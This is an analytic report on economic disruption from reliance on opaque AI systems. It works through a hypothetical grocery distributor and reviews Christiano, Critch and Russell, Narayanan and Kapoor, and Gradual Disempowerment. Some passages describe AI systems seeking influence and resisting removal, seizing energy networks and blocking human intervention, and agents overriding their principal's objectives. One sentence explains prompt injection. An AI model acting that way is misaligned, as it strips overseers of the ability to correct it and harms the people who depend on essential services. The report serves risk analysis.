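# Economic disruption from AI systems that firms and infrastructure rely on but people cannot quickly understand or correct

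## The scenario and the conditions it requires

Companies and the operators of power grids, payment networks, transport and communications are handing a growing share of their routine decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and governments discuss the risk that the economy comes to rely on these systems faster than people learn to supervise them. In this scenario, an organisation lets AI systems run an essential service and, over some years, loses the staff and habits it would need to run the service without them. When the systems go wrong, the people responsible cannot work out what is happening, or cannot fix it before stocks and spare capacity run out, and the disruption spreads to other organisations. This can happen without anyone intending harm and without unusually capable AI.

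### Agents, enterprise systems and critical infrastructure

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software or equipment. When a customer complains about a late delivery, a chatbot can draft an apology, while an agent with the right access can find another lorry, rebook the load and change the invoice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used products. It counted a product as an agent only if it worked with little supervision, broke a broad goal into steps, could change things outside the conversation and coped with incomplete instructions. Thirteen of the 30 were platforms for automating business tasks.

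An enterprise AI system consists of the models, agents and connected software that an organisation uses to run part of its business. What the organisation allows the agents to do matters as much as the model inside them. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) defines an enterprise agent as a system that combines a model's decisions with access to tools and delegated authority. Under this definition, a prompt that summarises a document need not be an agent. The definition also requires an owner, a record of what the agent did and a way to pass hard cases to a person. These requirements are sensible, but a firm could meet all of them and still respond too slowly in an emergency.

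Critical infrastructure means services whose interruption quickly harms the whole economy, such as electricity, water and payments. In 2001, the US Congress defined it as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*). The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities focuses on the service, defining an incident as an event that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so. That focus suits this report because a failure in the software that schedules a power station can disrupt supply without damaging the station.

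Some industry groups want AI itself on the list of critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency disagrees, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. The agency sees AI as a capability that depends on infrastructure, and thinks the critical parts are probably the data centres and communications networks beneath it. This is a fair description of AI as a product, but it leaves out cases where the infrastructure also depends on the AI. If a grid operator balances its network with a model that runs in a data centre on the same grid, neither the grid nor the model can restart without the other.

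### An invented distributor

A hypothetical grocery distributor supplies 1,000 shops. Its AI agents decide what each shop orders, set the prices and plan the lorry routes. The firm used to employ 400 planners for this work and has kept 40. The shops hold enough fresh stock for two days.

Each planner used to look after two and a half shops. If planners today can each handle as many by hand, the remaining 40 can look after 100 shops, a tenth of the total. They could cover more with cruder methods, such as sending every shop whatever it received last week, but this would lead to waste and shortages.

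The two days of stock are the firm's buffer, meaning the stock, spare capacity or cash that keeps a service going for a time after its supply fails. If the lorries stop altogether, the fresh food shelves are empty after two days. If the planners keep a fraction *f* of normal deliveries moving and share them evenly among the shops, the stock lasts 2 ÷ (1 − *f*) days, provided the food keeps. A tenth of normal deliveries would make the stock last a little over five hours longer, and half would make it last two days longer.

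### The four conditions

For the distributor's bad week to become the scenario described above, four things have to be true:

1. Dependence: the organisation cannot keep up an essential service if someone removes the AI system.
2. Opacity: the responsible people cannot tell why the system acted as it did, or what it will do next, in the time they have.
3. Slow correction: noticing the fault, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, repairing and recovering together take longer than the buffer lasts.
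4. Spread: the failure reaches beyond one firm.

If a firm does not depend on its AI system, a failure costs money but the service continues. If the distributor had kept its 400 planners practiced at ordering by hand, they would switch the agents off and take over, and shoppers might notice nothing worse than some odd prices. To do this, the firm needs more than written instructions. It needs a fallback, which is a staffed and tested way to continue without the AI system, perhaps at lower volume.

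Opacity is the least clearly necessary condition on the list, because an outage can do great damage without it. *Microsoft Says All Services Restored After Global Outage* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that Microsoft's services failed around the world for more than 24 hours in November 2026 and that the company ruled out AI as the cause. When engineers understand a fault, the outage is of a familiar kind, though it may still be long. Opacity adds to the harm by lengthening the diagnosis and making a restart hard to trust. If the distributor's staff never learn why the agents ordered ten times too much milk, they cannot know that the agents will not do it again. There is good reason to expect this problem with current models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by a team of more than 100 experts, finds that even developers often cannot meaningfully explain a model's behaviour,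 foresee particular failures or show that they will not occur.

A fault that is corrected quickly causes little disruption. If the planners find and reverse the milk fault and restore normal deliveries a day and a half after the lorries stopped, the shops sell from stock and few customers hear of it. If that takes five days and there is no fallback, the shops go about three days without fresh food. The condition is met only when repair takes longer than the stock lasts, so a firm can avoid it by repairing faster or holding more stock.

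If the failure does not spread, it is a disaster for the distributor but not for the economy, because customers can buy from a rival. Most AI incidents so far look like this. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, judged that their costs had been fairly modest and had fallen largely on the people or organisations that caused them. Failures could spread more widely, because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and agents that share a model may fail together. However, the *International AI Safety Report* notes that evidence of such failures in deployed systems remains limited. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an automated economy can be sturdier if it has spare capacity, a mix of suppliers and reliable fallbacks.

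All four conditions have to hold at once for the same service. This makes the scenario less likely than any one condition, though the difference may be smaller than it seems. If each condition had an even chance of holding, all four would hold together one time in sixteen if they were independent, and one time in two if they always occurred together. These numbers are arbitrary, but they show that multiplying the separate probabilities could make the scenario look much less likely than it is. The conditions are unlikely to be independent. When the distributor let 360 planners go, it became dependent on its agents and also lost most of the people who could have judged whether an unusual order was a mistake and who would have carried out a repair.

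### Wiener and the slowness of people

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the argument about time in a lecture in December 1959, long before such AI systems existed. He disputed the belief that, since nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, they can step in at any moment and change its course. As evidence, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) cites the checkers programs of the day, which could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

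He conceded that people can perhaps, in principle, understand any machine they build. But he argued that they may understand it only long after it has finished its task, and that criticism that comes too late cannot give them control. Because people act slowly, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can see it and brake.

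An off switch only helps if the operator learns in time that it should be used. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who can have sound muscles and still be unable to stand because the body sends no reliable signal of its own position. His commercial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

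The factory meets two of the four conditions. Correction was slow, and production was opaque in the sense that the owner could not see in time where it was heading. The factory does not meet the other two, because the owner could have stopped the line on any day had he known, and he alone bore the loss. Wiener therefore explains why people act too late, but not why people who do know might be unable to stop.

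### Christiano and the point past recovery

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), offered an explanation of that kind sixty years later. He told it as a two-part story in *What failure looks like* (2019).

In the opening part of the scenario, machine learning makes it far easier to pursue goals that people can measure over short periods, but helps much less with goals they cannot measure. For example, it is easier to optimise for reducing reported crime than for preventing crime. For a while, people notice when the measures diverge from what they want and correct them. As the systems grow more complex, making these corrections becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that over as well. In the distributor's case, this process could reduce its buffer of spare stock. The stock looks like waste until the firm needs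 it to survive, so agents that the firm scores on cost will tend to trim it, and the monthly figures will improve.

The other part concerns systems that come to seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to get it. They behave usefully as long as doing so gains them influence. Meanwhile, society passes a point after which it could not recover from what Christiano called a "correlated automation failure". He expected this failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems respond badly to the shock and make it worse. This exposes more systems to conditions unlike those they trained on, so they fail too, and frightened people make mistakes. Avoiding this would take a deliberate, large-scale effort to reduce dependence on the systems, which "might itself be very expensive". A later story about a "production web" of automated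 companies explains why competing firms would not pay for it.

The cascade in this scenario could happen even if the AI systems seek nothing. Christiano acknowledged that the immediate effects might look much like any other breakdown of a complex system, and accident research has long described such breakdowns without assuming that anyone intends harm. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, with little slack. Jackson extends the argument to "normal AI accidents", and *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies it to AI in critical infrastructure, where small faults can grow into system-wide outages.

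The claim that recovery is impossible is harder to support if the AI systems do not seek influence. Christiano thought the catastrophe would differ from an ordinary accident mainly because it would leave behind capable, influence-seeking systems that people probably could not get rid of. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, he added that after enough delegation, nearly everyone doing anything in the world, including AI workers, would oppose rolling it back. Without the motive to seek influence, broken systems would not resist repair, and people could replace them, though slowly and at great cost. Christiano also wrote that he did not know how often influence-seeking would arise, and that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. The economic scenario requires only that recovery take longer than the economy can easily withstand.

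### Job losses, investment losses, attacks and takeover

Four other dangers resemble this one closely enough to cause confusion.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, sets out the debate over whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. In each case the AI works as its owners intended, whereas this scenario concerns AI that fails. Job losses still matter here because the people who leave may be the ones who could have corrected the failure. Even if the distributor's 360 former planners had all found better work within a month, leaving the labour market unharmed, the firm would still have had nobody to call when the agents failed.

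A collapse of AI investment would be a loss for shareholders and lenders. US investment in advanced AI is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to Jackson, and investors could lose much of that money while every deployed system kept working perfectly. This financial danger would overlap with the danger of disruption from AI systems if a bankrupt provider switched off a model that other firms could not do without. Dependence and slow correction would then cause damage without opacity, since everybody would know exactly why the service had stopped.

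Unlike an accidental fault, a cyberattack involves an attacker who may change tactics while the defenders are still making repairs. But an attack can also set off the scenario. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a website or database to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. For the first few hours, the distributor's staff might be unable to tell this from an accidental fault, and their two days of stock would run down either way.

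A deliberate takeover would require AI systems that are both able to defeat human control and disposed to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, treats such loss of control separately from ordinary unreliability and judged that systems at that time lacked the necessary capabilities. Agents that fail by accident need neither the ability nor the disposition, but they can cause similar economic damage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a cost estimate for a scenario in which AI systems seize control of energy networks and block human intervention. If 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States went unmet for three months, the midpoint estimate is $2.26 trillion. An accidental blackout of the same size and length would cost as much, but a three-month duration is harder to justify for an accident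 because no AI system would be deliberately keeping engineers from restoring power.

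## Why competing firms might give up the ability to intervene

A fallback costs money every year, and a firm may go many years without using it. Suppose the grocery distributor had kept all 400 of its planners, at $60,000 each a year, while a rival kept only 40. The extra 360 would cost $21.6 million a year. If the distributor sold $2 billion of groceries a year at a 2% profit before that expense, the extra planners would use up more than half of its $40 million profit. The rival could spend the same money on lower prices, and shops would notice no other difference between the two firms until the rival's agents failed.

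*TASRA* (2023), by the Berkeley computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies. It includes a story in which this kind of pressure leads nearly every firm to give up control, although hardly anyone wants that outcome.

### The production web

Competing software companies in the story sell "management assistants" that read a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. One company adds a version that does engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs leave with generous payments. Some companies insist on keeping human workers, but they cannot match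 their rivals' prices, so they automate too or close. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight trade more and more with one another and with robotic factories, until the group can run without input from any other company. Critch and Russell call this group a production web.

The argument inside the story has four premises:

1. AI helps the firms that use it, and at first it helps their customers too.
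2. Competition rewards firms that automate their decisions, because they work faster and because other automated firms prefer to deal with them.
3. People cannot agree on when to slow down, or by how much.
4. The linked firms become necessary for basic needs and too opaque to audit.

The early benefits leave nobody with a strong reason to object while objecting would still be easy. The pressure to automate grows because automated firms prefer to deal with one another. If one supplier's agent can settle a price in seconds but the distributor needs a day for a manager to approve it, the supplier may sell its strawberries to somebody else. The distributor can tolerate that while most suppliers still employ people to negotiate, but as more suppliers automate, it stands to lose more deals by waiting for a manager's approval.

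By the time anyone worries, auditors can learn little, because the companies leave no records that a person could easily read. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. Nothing in that mixture protects people once the companies no longer need them as workers or customers. The companies begin to use up farmland and drinking water. People eventually agree that the companies are harmful, but by then they depend on the companies for food and power.

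The story ends with people trying to decide when and how to stop the production web by force. In the worst case, they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organise one. In the best case, which is closest to the economic scenario, they manage an orderly shutdown, and decades of economic dislocation follow, with deprivation and possibly famine. Most of the damage in that case comes from switching the systems off. Critch and Russell give no calculation for "decades". How long the dislocation lasted would depend on how many people still knew how to run a port or a power station, and on whether they could restart one industry while the others were still down.

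Critch had published earlier versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), where he varied the details to show that they mattered little. In one version managers automate first, and in another engineers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the flow of payments, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

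He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. A "robust agent-agnostic process" tends to continue like this no matter who takes each step. If competition is such a process, repairing or closing one company achieves little, because another will take its place. For example, a regulator that made only our distributor rehire its planners would mostly help the distributor's rivals.

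### Whether an automated chief executive would warn its board

Paul Christiano was not convinced by Critch's story, although his own story of failure also ends with systems that people cannot remove. In the discussion under Critch's post, he asked why companies would stop serving their shareholders if each company's AI did what its owners wanted. He argued that an automated chief executive of that kind could make the same trades as its rivals, just as efficiently, and still pay the proceeds to shareholders. He also asked why it would not discuss the danger openly with the board if it saw the economy heading for disaster.

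Critch answered that the board would already have given up the meetings where it could have had that talk. In this scenario, the board and the AI at first meet regularly so that the AI can learn what the board wants. These check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never agree to stop, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

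Christiano considered this a badly aligned AI, because an executive that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting further from what the board wants is a standard example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. He disputed the premise that competition makes owners give up control, since a company with a well-built AI could go faster and remain answerable to them. Critch defended that premise with another, that people cannot agree to slow down. A third participant suggested that the two disagreed about how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly off course and the boards have a bargaining problem, but if it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the main problem is the AI's alignment.

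Christiano also thought that competition was too weak to produce this ending. He imagined an owner who saves 95% of income in a world where the average is 99%, and estimated that the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the fall is a little under a third. On this view, people could spend a good deal on keeping control before competitors overtook them. But the estimate is about owners, and firms can afford less. A distributor with a 2% margin could lose most of its customers within a year by charging 1% more than its rival, even though its shareholders could move their money elsewhere and stay rich.

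Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, disputed the premise that nobody can agree to slow down. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together account for roughly two fifths of the world economy, and the AI industry is even more concentrated. He argued that the leading powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of what was coming. Critch's personal estimates were still a 10% or greater chance that rival cultures would gradually weaken their control of AI until humanity died out this century, and about a 3% chance at most that a single system would take over.

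These objections are stronger against extinction than against a long economic disruption. Governments that would act together to prevent extinction might not act together to make grocery distributors keep spare planners. And even a perfectly loyal AI executive can warn the board only about dangers it has noticed. If a distributor's agents misread a supplier's data and order ten times too much milk, they may not notice the error, and a board that has stopped its check-ins has lost one of its own chances to catch it.

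### Hanson's objection from economics

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's story, rather than Critch's, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* He treats an AI system as an agent in the economist's sense, meaning someone whom another person, the principal, pays for help. Agents usually know things that their principals do not, and they can use this to earn more or to do less of what the principal wants. Economists have studied the resulting losses to principals in great detail. Hanson thinks it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so a principal who gets twice as much from an agent also loses about twice as much and still comes out ahead. Christiano's story requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up far worse off than before.

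According to Hanson, nothing in this research shows that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet typically predict modest losses. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who must choose ministers to run the kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the child would do better with stupid ones. He argues that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different should have to show why.

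Hanson is right that capability alone is a poor reason for alarm. However, he also says that agents are harder to manage when principals cannot see what they know and do, when each agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. The economic scenario assumes several of these conditions. A firm that cannot interpret its agents' decisions and has let its planners go meets at least the first two, since it can dismiss a bad agent only if somebody else can do the work.

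A little direct evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, described in a reader's reply under Hanson's post. They gave a simple online shopping task to agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that both overrode their principal's objectives. The experiment shows that AI agents and their principals can conflict, which Hanson never denied, but not that the losses outgrow the gains. Both models are also now several generations old.

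### AI as normal technology

The fullest case against the competition argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies take decades to change the world because organisations have to rebuild their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

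Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing doesn't catch. A sepsis prediction tool that Epic sold to hospitals looked accurate in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for warning the doctor.

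They also think that firms have good reasons to keep control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This risk acts as a "natural check" on how much firms hand over. If this is right, the distributor's rival would do worse because of its carelessness, and the premise that competition rewards giving up control would be wrong. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

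But *AI as Normal Technology* accepts an important part of Critch's argument. It says that if a person has to approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. Suppose each of the distributor's 1,000 shops places 200 product orders a day. Forty planners who spent eight hours only reviewing orders would have less than six seconds for each. The paper therefore recommends controls that take less of people's time, such as monitoring that alerts people to unusual behaviour, automatic cut-offs, and actions that people can reverse. These would keep much of the speed, provided the designers had correctly guessed which problems to watch for.

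Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms sometimes race to cut safety. This happened in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where other people bore much of the cost of accidents, and they argue that regulation ended such races by making companies bear it themselves. Suppose a five-day failure at the distributor would cost the firm $50 million and cost shops and shoppers another $150 million, and that the extra planners would prevent all of it. At $21.6 million a year, the planners save the firm money only if such failures would otherwise happen more often than about once every two years and four months. Counting everyone's losses, they are worth having if failures would happen more often than about once every nine years. If the rate is between those two, a sensible firm will let the planners go, even though the public would be better off if it kept them.

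A regulator could close that gap by making the firm pay for the whole loss or by requiring a fallback from every distributor. Either measure would work less well for a very large firm. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a big enough company might do enormous damage before its carelessness bankrupts it.

### Adoption in software, finance and infrastructure

Software is a good place to test these predictions, because few rules hold back adoption and teams can test code before they release it. *November Inflection*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, treats the models released in late 2025 as a turning point. It quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand around then, after almost four decades of programming, and now directs agents that write it for him. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, agree that AI has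 compressed the work of carrying out tasks. But they argue that deciding what to build and delivering it to users will remain hard to automate however capable the models become. They also argue that the evidence already rules out sudden mass layoffs once AI passes some threshold.

So at least some programmers changed how they work much faster than factories adopted electricity, and people still decided what to build. This supports the premise that AI helps its users, but only partly supports the premise that they then hand over control. Someone in Tornhill's position can still refuse to release a program, but may be unable to repair one without help if their skills have faded from disuse.

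Both sides cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell use it to show how automated systems can do harm when nobody in particular is responsible, and note that people were able to step in and reverse the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as evidence that society adapts, because it led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far.

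The crash is evidence that competition can push firms to speeds at which people cannot follow each decision. It also weakens the premise that firms cannot agree to slow down, because circuit breakers stop all traders at once and none loses business by obeying. Such halts are harder to use elsewhere. Investors can do without a stock market for fifteen minutes, but halting the system that balances supply and demand on a power grid may cause a blackout if the operator has no fallback.

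Figures for how much banks and grid operators had delegated to AI agents by 2026 are hard to find, so the evidence on infrastructure is mostly examples, most of them chosen by sceptics. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Their original essay says that in nuclear reactors, narrow automatic tools handle tasks that need superhuman speed, while people keep overall control. *The last mile problem in AI*, from Brookings, argues that adoption is also delayed because adapting a general system to each specialised use is expensive, and many uses are too small to repay the expense. General-purpose agents may lower that cost, but a utility would still have to connect them to its own equipment and test them there.

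The guide also warns against counting access to AI as reliance on it. Most American doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, made a similar point to historians in November 2026. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, he says that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". He is describing people's lives in general, so his remark is weak evidence about the operators of payment systems.

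Slow adoption would give regulators and firms time to prepare, but it would not prevent dependence. Electricity was an ordinary technology that spread slowly, and few factories today could switch back to steam. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that gradual effects at first do not prove that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. Narayanan seems to expect executives to delegate a good deal to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts an interview in which he said that chief executives could, in the foreseeable future, defer to AI on most or all big decisions. If so, his remaining disagreement with Critch is largely about whether those executives will still be able to overrule the AI.

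Narayanan and Kapoor also think their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively, with each generation building a better one. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeated in July that the framework holds unless some such discontinuity occurs, but added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Gradual disempowerment

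*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from a group of companies to the whole of society. It argues that economies mostly serve people because they need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI systems do the work, wages shrink, and so does the spending from which companies learn what people want. Competition drives this change too, because firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind. AI also has advantages unrelated to the quality of its decisions. A firm can copy a trained system, unlike a human expert, and pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for it.

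In the milder outcome, people grow richer but lose control of the economy. Growth looks excellent, but it increasingly consists of AI systems building and running things for purposes that people do not understand. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and markets stop supplying some necessities. Financial markets may also move too fast for people to take part, and the economy may become too complex for anyone to make informed decisions about or regulate effectively.

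In this economic scenario, the loss of understanding matters more than the shortages, and it could happen while people were still growing richer. A government that cannot follow its own economy would struggle to tell a fault from an ordinary change in prices, and would not know which systems it could safely stop. This could happen without a closed production web or an AI system that disobeys. Kulveit and colleagues stress that each system may do exactly what its users asked while the systems' combined effect moves further from what people want.

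They also challenge the remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes and labour, and states that live on oil money tend to respond less. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way, and the companies would have plenty of money for lobbying. Asking the state to protect people from an automated economy could therefore leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

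The main objections to the production web also apply here. Christiano's question about shareholders is as hard to answer as it was for Critch, because if AI systems remain loyal to their owners, the proceeds of the automated economy still belong to people, who can spend them on food and oversight. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power in times of rapid change, as England's landed aristocracy found when entrepreneurs overtook it during the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people and did not starve, so the example supports the mild outcome much better than the harsh one. People who own no capital would depend on redistribution whether or not the AI systems were loyal.

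A sceptic can also reject Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that AI will eventually replace people in nearly all mental work, so that no new jobs replace the ones lost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI does more, a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what it should do and keeping it under control. If they are right, people will still be needed, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves argue that people's influence comes from being needed.

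The dispute is hard to settle with present data because there is no agreed measure of human influence over an economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. They regard limits on AI's role as mostly stopgaps, since the more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

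## When reliance on an AI system becomes hard to undo

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with supervising automatic equipment, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi restate for AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and grasp of the situation fade, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

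A more reliable system makes this worse. If the grocery distributor's ordering agents made mistakes every day, correcting them would keep the planners good at ordering. If the agents fail only once in five years, the planners get no practice. The firm's results look excellent, and nobody discovers that the planners have lost the skill until somebody has to take over.

### Use and dependence

An organisation can use an AI system heavily without depending on it, and official statistics measure only use. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% said yes, as did 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and 37% of those with 250 or more (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites later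 Census figures showing that the share in the largest group rose from 33% in January to 42% by August, compared with 22% of all firms.

Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than the share of firms that do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts AI use at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, or 32% when it weights firms by employment. About a third of finance and insurance firms used AI in May, against about 14% of retailers. Distribution Strategy's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that wholesale distributors are adopting AI more slowly than the economy as a whole, so a distributor that had handed its ordering to AI agents would be unusual. Comparisons with years before 2026 are unreliable because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use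 "in producing goods or services" to use in "any business function".

A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same answer as a firm that has dismissed its planners. Three further numbers would tell them apart:

- Surviving share: the fraction of normal output that the organisation can keep up after someone removes the AI system.
- Replacement time: how long it takes to get back to normal output with other software or with people.
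- Cost of running without it: the sales lost in the meantime, plus any lasting increase in expenses.

The distributor's 40 planners can look after 100 of its 1,000 shops by hand, so its surviving share is 10%. If it could hire and train 12 planners a week, replacing the 360 it dismissed would take 30 weeks. With sales of $2 billion a year, it would at first lose up to $35 million of sales a week, and about $520 million in total before it was back to normal. That is 13 times its annual profit before paying for the extra planners, so it would go bankrupt long before week 30. If it survived, the extra wages would be $21.6 million a year.

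If the firm had kept 200 planners, its surviving share would be 50%, it would need only 17 weeks to hire the rest, and it would lose about $160 million. Keeping more planners reduces the loss in two ways, because the firm can do more of the planning at the start and has fewer people to hire.

The surviving share alone can be misleading. A distributor might have 40 planners and also keep a second company's agents tested and ready to take over within a day. Its surviving share would also be 10%, but its shops could sell from stock until the second system was running. The arrangement would fail only if both systems broke down together.

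### Staff, skills, records and pace

Competition gives firms a reason to cut the staff and practice they would need to run without AI. The ability to go back can then disappear in four ways, of which the loss of skilled staff is the easiest to see. When the distributor dismisses 360 planners, its surviving share falls from 100% to 10% at once. The replacement time grows more slowly, as former planners move away, retire or forget. The firm could call them back in the first month, but after five years it would have to train new people, and the only people able to teach them would be the 40 remaining planners, who would also be trying to supply 100 shops.

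The planners who stay also lose skills. If their output by hand had fallen by a fifth, they could manage only 80 shops instead of 100. Planners who joined after the agents arrived might never have learned to order by hand.

Firms also rebuild their records and routines around the system. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes what remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system. The system's outputs stay in databases, where people treat them as fact, and staff still follow procedures that depend on it. For example, after the distributor's agents order ten times too much milk, those orders remain in the purchasing history. A planner who copies last month's orders to keep the shops supplied will repeat the mistake. The planner may also find that the list of suppliers' telephone numbers is out of date.

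The evidence for this mechanism is limited. The better documented of Frimpong's two cases is a Dutch tax authority algorithm that helped to produce false fraud accusations against about 26,000 families, many of whom were still waiting for compensation after the authority stopped using it. This shows that harm can outlast a system, but not that the agency was unable to work without it. The other case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong acknowledges that there is no independent account of what happened to the company's hiring afterwards.

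Finally, the work may speed up until people cannot do it. Suppose the agents plan deliveries for each shop twice a day, where planners used to do it once, and the shops have given up storage space they no longer need. Each planner can now look after only half as many shops. The 40 planners, already a fifth slower than they were, can cover only 40 shops, or 4% of the total. Even if all 400 original planners came back with their skills intact, they could cover only half the shops. Rehiring and training can restore staff and skills, but to return to the old pace the firm would also have to persuade its shops and suppliers to slow down.

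### What studies of skill loss have measured

The most direct evidence comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports the main figures from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which 19 experienced endoscopists worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks. When they worked without it afterward, their adenoma detection rate was 21% lower, in relative terms, than before the 12 weeks. A doctor who used to find adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients would find them in about 24.

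The effect was large and appeared in a short time, among experts doing an important task. But the study compared results before and after without randomisation, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference. It also does not show whether the doctors would have recovered after a month without AI. This matters for the distributor because a planner who is a fifth slower in the first week but back to normal in the third is a much smaller problem than one who stays slow.

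In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), some students had unrestricted access to GPT-4 over four 90-minute sessions. In a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A second group, whose version gave hints but not direct answers, did no worse than the students without AI. The students were still learning the material, so the experiment shows that people can fail to acquire a skill when a machine does the exercises, although Park and colleagues call the 17% drop "genuine deskilling". This is more relevant to a firm's new recruits than to its experienced staff. The second group's results suggest that the harm depends partly on how people use AI.

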